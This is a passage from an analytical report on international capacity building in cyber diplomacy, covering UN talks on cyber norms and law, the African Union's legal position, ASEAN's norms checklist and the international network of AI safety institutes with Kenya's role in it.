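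The final report does not refer to the paper. Many more states, including the African Group, wanted the report to recognise that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations. Ten states kept this out by calling the subject contentious: Belarus, Burkina Faso, China, Cuba, Eritrea, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. An early draft also explained when a cyber operation might count as a use of force, by comparing its scale and effects with those of conventional operations. The chair removed this after objections from Russia, Cuba, Iran and others. Many states had moved closer together on the law, but the consensus rule kept their agreement out of the text.

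### Old norms or new ones

Delegations spoke about norms more than 800 times without agreeing on a new one. Most participating states wanted to concentrate on the eleven existing norms. Canada, Germany and the United States argued that the real problem was that governments did not comply with existing rules, and that a new treaty would not fix this.

Russia, Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and Nicaragua were among the states that considered voluntary norms too weak. Russia and six partners circulated a draft convention. Cuba and Iran added that the 2015 experts had not represented most of the world, and that the states left out should be able to add their own norms. Russia also objected on grounds of unequal capacity. It argued that voluntary norms benefit only states with advanced technical capabilities, although it was itself one of the most capable states taking part.

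Smaller states took different positions on new norms. Fiji, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, warned against adding norms without consensus or a clear analysis of what the existing ones lacked. Others made proposals when the chair invited ideas in 2024. Over the course of the talks, Algeria, Bangladesh, El Salvador and South Africa all suggested new norms, some of them about artificial intelligence. Singapore, Egypt and Brazil thought that states could develop new norms while implementing the existing ones, and all states had formally agreed to this in 2022. The agreement changed little. In their statements on adopting the final report, states still expected opposite things from the permanent body.

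The disagreement extended even to the checklist, which contained no new obligations and only listed practical steps a government could take under each of the eleven norms. Ireland called it an effective tool for capacity building. In 2024 Egypt and the United States had reservations, and by 2025 Russia and Iran opposed adopting it, arguing that states had not fully discussed it. An earlier draft of the final report would have adopted the checklist, but the final version only commits states to keep discussing and updating it. Some accounts list the checklist among the group's achievements, although it remains a draft.

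Offering help with a checklist is unlikely to persuade states that object to it on principle. UNIDIR's national survey, a more modest tool, did better with willing states. It lets a government assess its own progress and find its gaps, and Ghana and South Korea reported that it had helped them make domestic policy.

### The voluntary fund

States also disagreed about capacity building itself, especially over a proposed UN fund to pay for it. In 2023 only a minority wanted the fund, including Iran, Pakistan and Syria. By 2025 the African Group, Brazil, Egypt, Kiribati and Uruguay were asking for it too. Supporters argued that governments may feel some pressure to please donors who pay for their diplomats' travel, and that a UN-managed fund would let developing countries take part on an equal footing.

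The United States, the European Union, Canada, France and Vanuatu were sceptical. They cited the UN's budget crisis; member states owed the organisation 760 million dollars at the end of 2024. They also feared duplication, because the Women in Cyber Fellowship already paid for diplomats to attend. These states were thus using a programme that helped developing countries to speak as an argument against something that many of those countries then asked for. Vanuatu, which has sent fellows, may have been content with the existing arrangement or reluctant to contradict its donors.

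The most revealing dispute arose from the proposals to tie access to the fund to the checklist or the norms. States had accepted the words "without conditions" in 2021. Some thought these words ruled out only political conditions set by donors, while others thought they ruled out the proposed requirements too. The sponsors presumably wanted the link so they could know that the money was supporting the framework, as intended.

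Under the stricter version of the condition, a state would have to show that it had implemented the norms before it received help, so the states that most need the fund would find it hardest to qualify. A requirement only to fill in the checklist would be easier to meet, because a government could do that to find out what it lacks. But states had not adopted the checklist, so even this requirement would have turned a disputed document into a test for receiving money.

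The fund's supporters and opponents were therefore arguing about the connection between aid and norms, which the case for capacity building depends on. Some recipients will see the aid as pressure if donors insist on the connection, but without it recipients may take the help and make no progress on the norms. Makumane and Martynova think the disagreement over these two words kept the fund from moving beyond further discussion.

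Delegations also disagreed about whether companies and foundations should contribute money. Argentina, Mauritius, Mexico and Nigeria wanted them to, while Russia and Nicaragua did not. In the final report, states agreed that the UN should manage any fund and that the fund should draw as far as possible on existing initiatives. They did not create a fund, and they also postponed a proposed UN fellowship programme. Arab and African delegations complained that a thematic group on capacity building would lack credibility from the start without predictable funding.

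### Why the group reached consensus at all

Russia invaded Ukraine two months after the second group's first session, but the group still adopted every one of its reports by consensus. Dominioni and Persi Paoli give three reasons. First, delegates worked hard and were willing to compromise, and some quietly carried proposals between the camps. Second, the chair, Burhan Gafoor, moved in small steps and sent out questions before each session to focus the debate. In March 2023, for example, one of his questions concerned partnerships with companies, and delegations began to discuss how outsiders could contribute to capacity building instead of whether they should. Third, the UN Secretariat and other UN bodies wrote technical papers on request and trained delegates.

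Capacity building has a small part in this explanation. Dominioni and Persi Paoli write that simulations and exercises, including a workshop on international law that UNIDIR held in 2023, made delegations better able to engage with the substance. UNIDIR is again judging its own work, and the chapter has no measure of how well delegations negotiated before and after. The claim is plausible, but it concerns only the quality of discussion. Dominioni and Persi Paoli attribute the lack of a more ambitious result to the dispute over old and new norms, a worsening security climate, and governments' fear of outside interference in their domestic affairs, none of which training removes.

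In *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Devanny (2025) thinks the July 2025 celebrations were excessive. He calls the eleven norms "perfunctory, self-evident truths" at best, and at worst so often broken that they undermine confidence in the whole exercise. Diplomats can agree on a text while their own government's military and intelligence services carry on as before. Nobody holds them to account, and public accusations do not seem to deter the states that face them.

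Devanny nevertheless regards capacity building as arguably the greatest tangible achievement of cyber diplomacy. On this reading, aid is valuable because it makes countries harder to attack, whether or not it leads them to agree on anything. He expects more from bilateral and regional work than from another UN forum, and he worries that the United States and the United Kingdom are cutting their aid and diplomatic staff. He gives no figures to show that conduct has worsened, only a general impression that cybercrime has increased and more malware is hidden in infrastructure. But Meyer, who is much more positive about the UN process, also writes that states have often broken the norms.

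*Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, also distinguishes participation from results. It credits fellowships with helping delegations from Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific contribute strongly, but reports no progress on the main disputes, which were over a treaty, humanitarian law, the role of companies and civil society, and new topics such as misinformation.

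The article also describes a loss of expertise among donors. Michele Markoff and Andrey Krutskikh, who had led for the United States and Russia since the first expert group, have both left, and many European governments now send more junior people. China's Wang Lei is the longest-serving delegate and uses his experience effectively. China helped block a paragraph on states' responsibility for proxies operating from their territory, and many developing countries increasingly take its side on such questions. Western donors have been paying to improve other delegations' negotiating skills while letting their own decline, which matters if those skills affect the outcome.

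### The Global Mechanism

In July 2025 states also bargained over the permanent body's thematic groups. The chair first proposed three groups, on resilience and threats, international law, and capacity building. The United States opposed the group on law because some states planned to use it to seek binding obligations. The EU and Australia preferred not to separate law from the other topics, and China thought a group on law would upset the balance between law and norms. The United States and Canada also objected to a group solely for capacity building, but African and Latin American states strongly wanted one. States created two groups, a general one for specific challenges and one for capacity building. Capacity building was the only part of the framework to get its own group, probably because nobody feared that discussing it would produce a new legal duty.

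The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with a plenary each year and a review conference at the end. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that the main dispute at the organisational session in March 2026 was over who should appoint the leaders of the thematic groups. Delegations again asked for a working portal and a voluntary fund, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

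The first substantive session, in July 2026, showed little sign of movement on norms. States adopted a two-year agenda by consensus. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian association's account on namib.online. The chair, Egriselda López, named Australia and Egypt to lead the group on specific challenges, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the group on capacity building. Most delegations welcomed the choice, but UNIDIR records that Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those that wanted all members to elect or approve the leaders.

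States vetoed 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give a reason. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that many of these organisations run networks or respond to incidents, and so have knowledge that the thematic groups need. It also warns that a permanent body may deepen inequalities between delegations. Small missions may not have enough staff to follow two groups, and some delegates asked for interpretation because they could not otherwise follow technical discussions. Without a deadline like the OEWG's, states may also feel less pressure to compromise.

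Both thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA. The capacity-building group will discuss the basic capacities a state needs to protect critical infrastructure and implement the existing framework. It can draft recommendations, but they will need consensus among all states in the plenary.

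## Regional cases: the African Union's legal position and ASEAN's norms checklist

While UN members argued over law and norms, two regional organisations finished texts on the same subjects. In January 2024 the African Union (AU), which has 55 members, adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Later that year ASEAN, then with ten members, completed a checklist for carrying out the eleven UN norms. Governments had paid for training in both regions beforehand, so these cases look like better support than anything at the UN for the claim that capacity building produces agreement.

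### How the African Union wrote its position

In November 2022 the AU's Peace and Security Council told the organisation's law commission to draft a joint statement and help members form their own positions, according to allAfrica's *The African Union Takes Significant Steps Towards Establishing a Common African Position*. Mohamed Helal, the special rapporteur, wrote the draft and later described the process in EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. The AU also prepared a questionnaire for its members on sovereignty, espionage, the use of force and other topics, according to Assefa (2024), an AU lawyer.

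Helal began with training. Western states had issued most of the national positions, which he attributes to other states having too few lawyers and technical experts with time for the subject. Canada's foreign ministry funded and helped organise a course for more than 200 African diplomats, experts and government lawyers. It ran online in March 2023, in Addis Ababa in June and in New York in July. The teachers included Michael Schmitt, Liis Vihul and Marko Milanovic, whom Helal describes as editors of the Tallinn Manual, an influential guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations. The organisers also invited African jurists to question and criticise their teaching.

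The training and the drafting overlapped. Helal submitted his first draft in May 2023, before the sessions in Addis Ababa and New York, so those sessions cannot have shaped it. But each session ended with a closed briefing on the current draft, which could have affected how governments responded to it. Late that year, diplomats, lawyers, intelligence officers and engineers negotiated the text in Tunisia, at a meeting that Germany and the United Kingdom helped pay for. They agreed on all but a few paragraphs and settled those in January. The Council adopted the position unanimously on 29 January 2024, and the AU's Assembly endorsed it in February, according to Luiss' *The Digital Scramble for Africa*.

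Technical knowledge changed the text in at least one place. Forensic experts from Cameroon and Tanzania explained how hard it could be for African states to stop attacks launched from their territory, so the negotiators put more emphasis on international cooperation. Moroccan specialists described the different kinds of intrusion to the lawyers during the debate on sovereignty. But these experts already worked for African governments, and Helal does not credit the Canadian course with their expertise.

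### Sovereignty: the AU and its donors

Governments disagree about whether a foreign intelligence service violates international law if it breaks into a ministry's server in Nairobi and copies files without damaging anything. The table compares the AU's view with those of France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada. Canada paid for the course.

| | Can a cyber operation break the law just by violating sovereignty? | Is it unlawful to enter a foreign system without doing harm? | Must a state act against attacks from its own territory? |
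|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as its means allow |
| France | Yes | It may be | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | No, if the effects are negligible | It "is expected to" once it knows |
| United Kingdom | No | No, unless it breaks some other rule | Only as a voluntary norm |
| United States | Unsettled | Not in itself | Only as a voluntary norm |

The AU has the strictest view of the five. Its members reject any minimum threshold of harm, according to CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. They argue that technical capabilities are so unequal that only the most powerful states could take advantage of a threshold.

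France comes closest to the AU's position, holding that unauthorised state intrusions into French systems may violate its sovereignty, according to Chatham House. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) lists only France, Iran and Switzerland as having taken the AU's side before 2024. Germany and New Zealand were among the states that required some harm for a violation.

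The British view is furthest from the AU's. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) treats sovereignty as a general principle that creates no specific ban beyond the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The general counsel of the US Defense Department endorsed this view, according to CCDCOE. Brian Egan, an earlier State Department legal adviser, had said government lawyers were still studying when an operation violates sovereignty. But according to Visek's *International Law and Cyberspace* (2025), he did not think remote operations on another state's territory were unlawful in themselves, especially if they had little or no effect.

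Canada had published its position in 2022, the year before the course. Global Affairs Canada's *International Law applicable in cyberspace* says that espionage does not breach sovereignty, and that an operation that forces the victim to reinstall an operating system probably does not either. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) reports that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual also thought a breach required harmful effects. AU members therefore rejected the views on sovereignty held by the three governments that had paid for the process and by most contributors to the manual their teachers had edited.

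### Intervention, due diligence and aid

The AU also reads the ban on intervention broadly. Intervention requires coercion, but AU members think that coercion need not remove a government's choice completely and that an unsuccessful attempt is also unlawful. Canada defines coercion as effects that "deprive, compel, or impose an outcome" on a state in matters it may decide for itself. The UK defines it less precisely but gives examples, such as changing the result of an election or attacking essential medical services.

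AU members accepted a binding duty of due diligence, although many of them would struggle to police their networks. They could accept it because it depends on each state's means. A government must take feasible steps against an attack that it knows or should have known about, but it does not have to guarantee success. Better capacity therefore brings heavier obligations, because a state with a new monitoring centre can detect and stop more attacks. The British government, which has far more capacity, regards the same duty as voluntary. These positions count against the argument that states hold back from accepting rules because they cannot comply.

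In a section on capacity building that Algeria proposed, AU members ask that help respect sovereignty, meet needs the recipient has identified, and protect the confidentiality of national policies and plans. Governments that regard every unauthorised entry into their systems as unlawful have an obvious reason to care what foreign advisers can see.

### Closer to the donors or better able to disagree

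The AU agrees with its donors on some of the questions that broke up the 2017 expert talks. AU members affirm that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in armed conflict, and that a large enough cyber operation can count as an armed attack and justify self-defence.

Even here the agreement is partial. AU members reserved their position on countermeasures and want more study of whether a state may defend itself against an imminent attack. The UK accepts that it may. AU members also think a state accusing another must substantiate its claim. This is closer to Russia's position than to those of Canada and the UK, which recognise no legal duty to publish evidence. The common position also did not determine what every member would do at the UN. Two members, Burkina Faso and Eritrea, were among the ten states that kept its 2025 report from affirming that humanitarian law applies to cyber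 operations.

The course probably did more to help African governments state their views precisely than to change them. It is hard to be sure, because there was no earlier joint position to compare with the final one. But if the donors had mainly been teaching their own doctrine, the final position on sovereignty should have reflected it. Homburger's warning that donors can use training to spread their own norms does not fit this case well, perhaps because the organisers had African jurists challenge the foreign teachers in front of the class.

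### The spread of legal positions

In *International law*, a chapter of the UNIDIR study, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) count 23 states that had published a national position by December 2021. Twelve more published one during the second OEWG, and Belgium and Slovenia did so afterwards, bringing the total to 37. The AU issued a collective position, and the EU issued its own in 2024. If each state counts once, 102 of the UN's 193 members now have a national or collective position, but 65 of them have only a collective one.

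Kenya is the only African state among the 37, and it published its position before the AU course. Botswana, Malawi, Mauritius and Senegal have told the UN that they are preparing theirs. The training helped produce one detailed joint text, but the national statements that the AU encouraged its members to write have been slow to appear.

More states also joined the legal debate at the UN. Forty-four spoke on international law in the first session of the second OEWG and 73 in the last, with a peak of 81 in the eighth. Several delegations attributed the increase to training and help with national positions. The numbers fit that explanation, although they varied a good deal between sessions.

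China, Cuba, Iran and Russia have also published positions, so publishing one does not necessarily bring a state closer to the others. States broadly agree that the UN Charter applies, that they must settle disputes peacefully, and that an operation can be unlawful even if it is too small to count as force. They disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule, whether due diligence is a legal duty and when self-defence applies.

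Some positions are vague enough to avoid the dispute. In the UN's 2021 collection, Singapore accepted that a cyber operation could violate sovereignty "in certain circumstances" without explaining which ones. Switzerland, which Opinio Juris counts on the AU's side, wrote that sovereignty protects systems against unauthorised intrusion, but that it was still unclear what counts as a violation.

### How ASEAN made its checklist

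ASEAN agreed on norms before most of the training took place. Its ministers saw value in practical regional norms as early as 2016, according to RSIS (2018), a research school in Singapore. In 2018 they accepted all eleven UN norms in principle (ASEAN, 2023), which no other regional organisation had done.

Japan's training centre in Bangkok opened the same year, and Singapore's regional centre opened a year later. The Bangkok centre mainly teaches officials and operators of critical infrastructure to handle incidents, examine malware and collect digital evidence. Singapore's centre also trains response teams, but it adds courses on cyber strategy, legislation, international law and norms, so it is more likely to reach people who write diplomatic positions. Singapore had run a smaller programme since 2016, which may have contributed to the ministers' decision.

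The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and the UN disarmament office started work on the checklist in 2020, according to the agency's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity*. Bernama, Malaysia's news agency, reported that Singapore and Malaysia led the project and completed it in September 2024. UNIDIR helped with the final version. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute ran a separate programme with the British and Australian governments to help ASEAN members apply the norms, and Hogeveen's *The UN norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace* is the resulting guide.

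For each norm, ASEAN (2025) lists voluntary steps under five "pillars", along with training that would help a state take them. Some of the steps come from the UN chair's draft checklist. ASEAN was able to finish its version partly because members "do not need to implement all steps".

### One norm, step by step

Norm (c), that a state should not knowingly allow others to use its territory for wrongful acts, is short but can require a lot.

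| Pillar | What a state should have in place |
|---|---|
| Policy | A strategy for acting against malicious incidents, and policies to prevent the misuse of systems on its territory |
| Operational | A national response team with written procedures, a channel for warnings from abroad, active monitoring and a specialised agency |
| Technical | Secure equipment, staff to maintain it, and experts who can identify and disrupt an attack |
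| Legal | Officials who understand due diligence, and police with the powers and training to arrest attackers |
| Diplomacy | Regular talks with other states about norms and new threats |

Suppose attackers use servers in one ASEAN state to shut down a hospital in another. The victim's government notifies the state hosting the servers. That state should acknowledge the message, which does not mean accepting the accusation, and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act occurred. Its response team then has to find the servers, its technical staff have to stop the traffic, and its police may have to make an arrest. The rest of the system is of little use if no one reads the warnings or the police have no power to act.

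Norm (f), on not damaging critical infrastructure, mostly requires governments to refrain from certain actions, but ASEAN's checklist also includes steps to take. Members should have their armed forces and other agencies with offensive capabilities agree not to attack such infrastructure in breach of international law, and should set up independent oversight, for instance by a parliamentary committee. A donor can help design such a committee, but the government must be willing to let the committee see what the intelligence services are doing.

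The same norm also shows a weakness in the method. Each government defines "critical infrastructure" and "knowingly support" an attack for itself, so two members could complete every step and still disagree about whether one of them had broken the norm.

### What ASEAN members have done since

There appears to be no public record of which steps each member has taken, and the checklist has no column for reporting or verifying progress. Soon after the checklist's release, The Strategist's *ASEAN cyber norms need broad stakeholder engagement* argued that implementation would be the hard part. Priyandita (2026) finds capacity across the region "starkly uneven" and sees a risk that the checklist will become "an annual box-ticking ritual". The most visible joint step is a regional incident response team, and Malaysia was the first to coordinate its task force.

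UNIDIR's records can be used to compare how active each member was in the UN's legal debate, but this is evidence of participation and stated positions, not conduct.

| ASEAN member | Times it spoke on international law, 2021–2025 | Published national legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 27 | No |
| Singapore | 23 | Yes |
| Vietnam | 21 | No |
| Indonesia | 20 | No |
| Thailand | 18 | Yes |
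| Philippines | 13 | No |
| Laos | 5 | No |
| Brunei | 1 | No |
| Cambodia | 1 | No |
| Timor-Leste (joined ASEAN in 2025) | 1 | No |
| Myanmar | 0 | No |

Six ASEAN members gave 122 of the 130 statements. Brunei is rich and could send officials to the same regional centres as Malaysia, but it spoke once. Access to training does not explain that gap, which probably depends more on how much each foreign ministry cares about the subject. ASEAN has no joint legal position like the AU's, even though Singapore's centre teaches international law. RSIS's *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025) lists clearer legal positions among the region's remaining priorities.

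In APLN's *After the Checklist*, Priyandita proposes that willing ASEAN members pool their forensic skills to identify attackers jointly, starting with criminals and proxies rather than governments. He argues that without something like this, breaking a norm has no consequences. Donors know how to build facilities such as a shared laboratory, but members would still have to decide whether to name a neighbour as the attacker.

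### Which capacities the norms require

Researchers at Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studied the same problem for all states. In *Cybersecurity Capacities for the Application of UN Cyber Norms*, they drew on existing literature and expert roundtables to identify the capacities that states need to implement and adhere to the norms, some of which had received little attention. They also proposed a model of how a country's circumstances affect whether it applies the norms, so they do not treat capacity as sufficient. The list of capacities is preliminary and rests on expert judgement. Testing it would require checking whether states behave differently after acquiring those capacities.

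### Whether the regions already agreed

Both organisations had advantages that the UN talks lacked. The United States, Russia and China belong to neither, so none of them could block a text. The AU gave one drafter a mandate and set its working group a deadline. Its legal position left out countermeasures, one of the subjects that had divided the UN experts. In ASEAN, two committed governments did most of the work on a checklist that created no new duties.

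The cases of other regional organisations suggest that membership matters more than training. The EU agreed on a common legal position although its members are mostly donors. The Organization of American States, which includes the United States, worked to make national views more transparent but has not produced a common position.

ASEAN members accepted the norms first, and that decision led to the checklist and most of the training. The simplest explanation is therefore that members already agreed. The training may have improved their conduct since then, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

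The AU case is less clear. Helal concedes that its members' broadly aligned political interests made adoption easier. Opinio Juris also described the result as unsurprising, because nearly all AU members are much more likely to suffer low-level cyber operations than to launch them. Such governments have good reason to want a strict rule on sovereignty whether or not anyone trains their lawyers. Still, only one AU member had published a legal position before 2023, and common interests alone do not produce dozens of paragraphs of agreed law. The training and funded meetings probably helped the AU reach a detailed text sooner, while its members' interests determined the content.

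African states then took their position to the UN, where Nigeria presented the African Group's views on sovereignty to the second OEWG. Israel and others did not want the OEWG to decide whether sovereignty is a binding rule. In the 2025 final report, states agreed that sovereignty applies to what they do in cyberspace. They left open whether it is a binding rule and recorded their diverse views on sovereignty and due diligence.

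## The international network of AI safety institutes

The African Union and ASEAN could agree on texts partly because no great power belongs to either. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024, is also a small group, but the United States founded it and most countries are not members. One of its founding aims was to help more countries take part in AI safety work. Kenya, its only African member, is the best available test of whether that help changes anything.

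### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, so that a government does not have to rely on what developers tell it. Its main work is evaluation, or structured tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether a user can get past its safeguards with the right prompts. Institutes also do research, build testing software and write guidelines for industry.

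An institute needs more than skilled staff. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) also lists computing power, test data, scoring tools, lasting funding and access to the models. A tester who can only send questions to a model and read its answers will miss problems that someone with access to its internal workings could find. A donor can pay for computers and training, but only the developer can hand over an unreleased model, and the developer's home government may object. This makes AI testing different from most cyber aid, since a country can train an incident response team without anyone else's permission.

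### How the Network began

The United States and the United Kingdom announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network to link the institutes. Germany and Italy signed the network's founding statement and were potential members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. But in September, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed Kenya as the final member instead.

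The members met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) made research, testing, shared guidance and inclusion its four priorities. To promote inclusion, members planned to share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development" and hoped to increase others' capacity to take part.

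Little money came with this aim. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to a fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the US standards agency that houses the American institute. Only the American share, $3.8 million through USAID, was meant to build capacity in other countries, and the announcement earmarked none of it for Kenya. The US government closed USAID the next year and may never have spent all of the $3.8 million.

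### Ten members with unequal means

The figures in the table come from CSIS and date from 2024, when most of the institutes were only months old. At that time, an established institute typically had a budget of about $10 million a year and a staff of 20 to 30. A dash means CSIS gives no separate figure.

| Member | Institute or host body | Staff or money in 2024 | Powers and access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
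| Australia | None announced by late 2024 | – | No regulatory role |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million pledged, period unspecified | No regulatory role |
| European Union | Safety unit of the EU AI Office | About 50 staff expected | Regulator under the EU's AI Act |
| France | Two research bodies, later a national institute (INESIA) | – | No regulatory role |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | No regulatory role |
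| Kenya | None announced by late 2024 | – | No regulatory role |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | – | No regulatory role |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – | No regulatory role |
| United Kingdom | Science and technology ministry | About £50 million a year | No regulatory role; developers share unreleased models voluntarily |
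| United States | NIST | $47.7 million increase requested for the institute and related AI work | No regulatory role; leading developers promised access for tests |

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had several times the usual budget. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it still has no legal power to make companies share their models. If its testers find a dangerous ability, they cannot force the developer to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, adds that an institute that depends on companies for access may lose it by criticising them too strongly, while a company can advertise that a government tested its model without publishing the results.

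### Kenya's institute

Kenya joined the Network before saying whether it would set up an institute. Its delegate in San Francisco was Philip Thigo, President William Ruto's special envoy on technology, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. By 2026 Kenya had an institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it had its own computing power. Membership probably gave the government a reason to create the institute, since the Network's work consists of technical projects that need technical staff.

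The institute does not seem to have a large role in Kenyan policy. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes a Cabinet committee created in June 2026, a draft AI policy and an AI bill. The draft policy would add a steering committee, a council and several working groups. CIPIT does not mention the institute.

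Kenya has contributed mainly to the Network's joint tests. In a February 2025 exercise, its staff reviewed AI models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. For a test of AI agents that July, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from the institutes leading that exercise, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Both reports list Kenyan staff as co-authors.

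In return Kenya got a seat, practical experience, credit and temporary use of test results that Singapore produced on its own platform. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model itself, had any right to renew its access or could reuse the tests it had helped to write. Kenya can use Britain's testing software, Inspect, but so can anyone, because it is open source.

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over what to test and how to score it from control over the computers and access to models. Kenya gained some of the first between the two exercises, but none of the second. They call Kenya's position "extractive collaboration" and argue that more resources on the same terms would not help, because the leading institutes would still decide what counts as harm.

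That label seems harsh, since Kenya's role grew within five months and its staff received credit. The evidence comes entirely from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members'. Adan and colleagues also accept that Kenya may have chosen its role. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either. CSIS had recommended this division of labour in 2024, with the American, British and Singaporean institutes doing more and newer members such as Kenya and Australia contributing in specialised ways.

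Like Kenya, Australia had announced no institute by late 2024, but it ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises. Australia is far richer than Kenya, and nothing suggests that the Network supplied what it needed to run them. Two countries are limited evidence, but the Network seems to have given members a place to use their existing capacity more than it built new capacity.

Kenya was also active in AI diplomacy before it joined the network. Thigo joined the UN's advisory body on AI in October 2023, and in March 2024 Kenya co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The source for these facts is *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, a very favourable account by Opoku, the founder of an African AI governance index. Opoku thinks that other African governments lack coordination more than resources, and praises Kenya for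 appointing an envoy who understands both technology and diplomacy. The account helps to explain how Kenya won its seat, but not why it still has no recorded means of testing a model by itself.

Even if Kenya's policies now changed, it would be hard to credit the Network, because Kenya has many other partners. The British High Commissioner has promoted an AI partnership between Britain and Kenya (The Standard, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). In September 2026 Kenya signed a declaration on research and responsible AI with the American developer Anthropic (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Kenya is also to lead an African initiative on AI safety (Capital FM Kenya, 2026, *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*). Thigo said that discussions on AI safety had gained momentum after a session between Ruto and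 President Emmanuel Macron of France. The declaration with Anthropic might give Kenya the model access it has not obtained through the Network, although Kenya's institute would then depend on a company it may need to criticise.

### Countries outside the Network

The Network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its founding, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If each EU country is counted once, the ten members represent 35 of the UN's 193 member states, or 18 percent. No Latin American or South Asian country belongs to the Network.

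Membership stayed the same while more governments set up institutes. India is not a member, although Wählisch counts it among the countries with an institute and the Network planned discussions at India's AI summit in February 2026. Brazil is neither a member nor on Wählisch's list. China attended the Bletchley summit but was not in the founding group and has not joined since. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* described China as "notable by its absence" from that group.

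In June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute. Germany is already represented indirectly through the EU. Four German cities are competing to host the institute, and its purpose is still in dispute. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, employment, healthcare and policing as well.

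Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that a new centre in Eswatini is meant to reduce African businesses' reliance on outside assessments. The centre's founders evidently do not think one African seat in the Network is enough.

China's absence from the Network matters most for the question of agreement. The UN expert group of 2015 was also small, but it included China, Russia and the United States, so its report was a bargain among rivals. The Network's members are mostly American allies and close partners, so their agreements show only that like-minded governments can work together.

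### Why the Network dropped "safety"

Members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, presented the Network's work as a way to build trust in AI, which the government linked to faster adoption and new jobs.

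Outside observers noticed that the Network had dropped "safety" from its name, and MLex ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described a move from "institutional safety frameworks" to comparable measurement, without objecting to it. Wählisch's criticism is sharper but concerns the American institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. Wählisch takes this as proof that a new government can easily redirect such a body. The Network changed its own name about half a year later. Its members did not cite the American change as a reason, but the two decisions were probably connected.

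In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026), the American centre promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" within the Network and said it wanted technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". National interest was already a motive under the previous administration, when the US government presented the Network as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation. CSIS had also recommended the Network as a place to influence the European rules that American companies would have to follow.

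The change is defensible because a programme about measurement may have kept the United States involved when one about safety would not have. The United States took no part in the joint test of July 2025, but it hosted the San Diego meeting that December. Institutes can agree on how to score a test even if their governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. The chair of the second UN working group on cybersecurity did something similar when he removed contested language on international law to save the consensus.

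The drawback is that members can now agree without settling what should follow from a bad test result. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the policies AI companies use to manage severe risks. But the best practice document the Network completed in 2026 is about how to run and report evaluations. The British announcement of the new name also did not repeat the 2024 pledge to increase the capacity of countries outside the group.

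### Britain's loss of access in 2026

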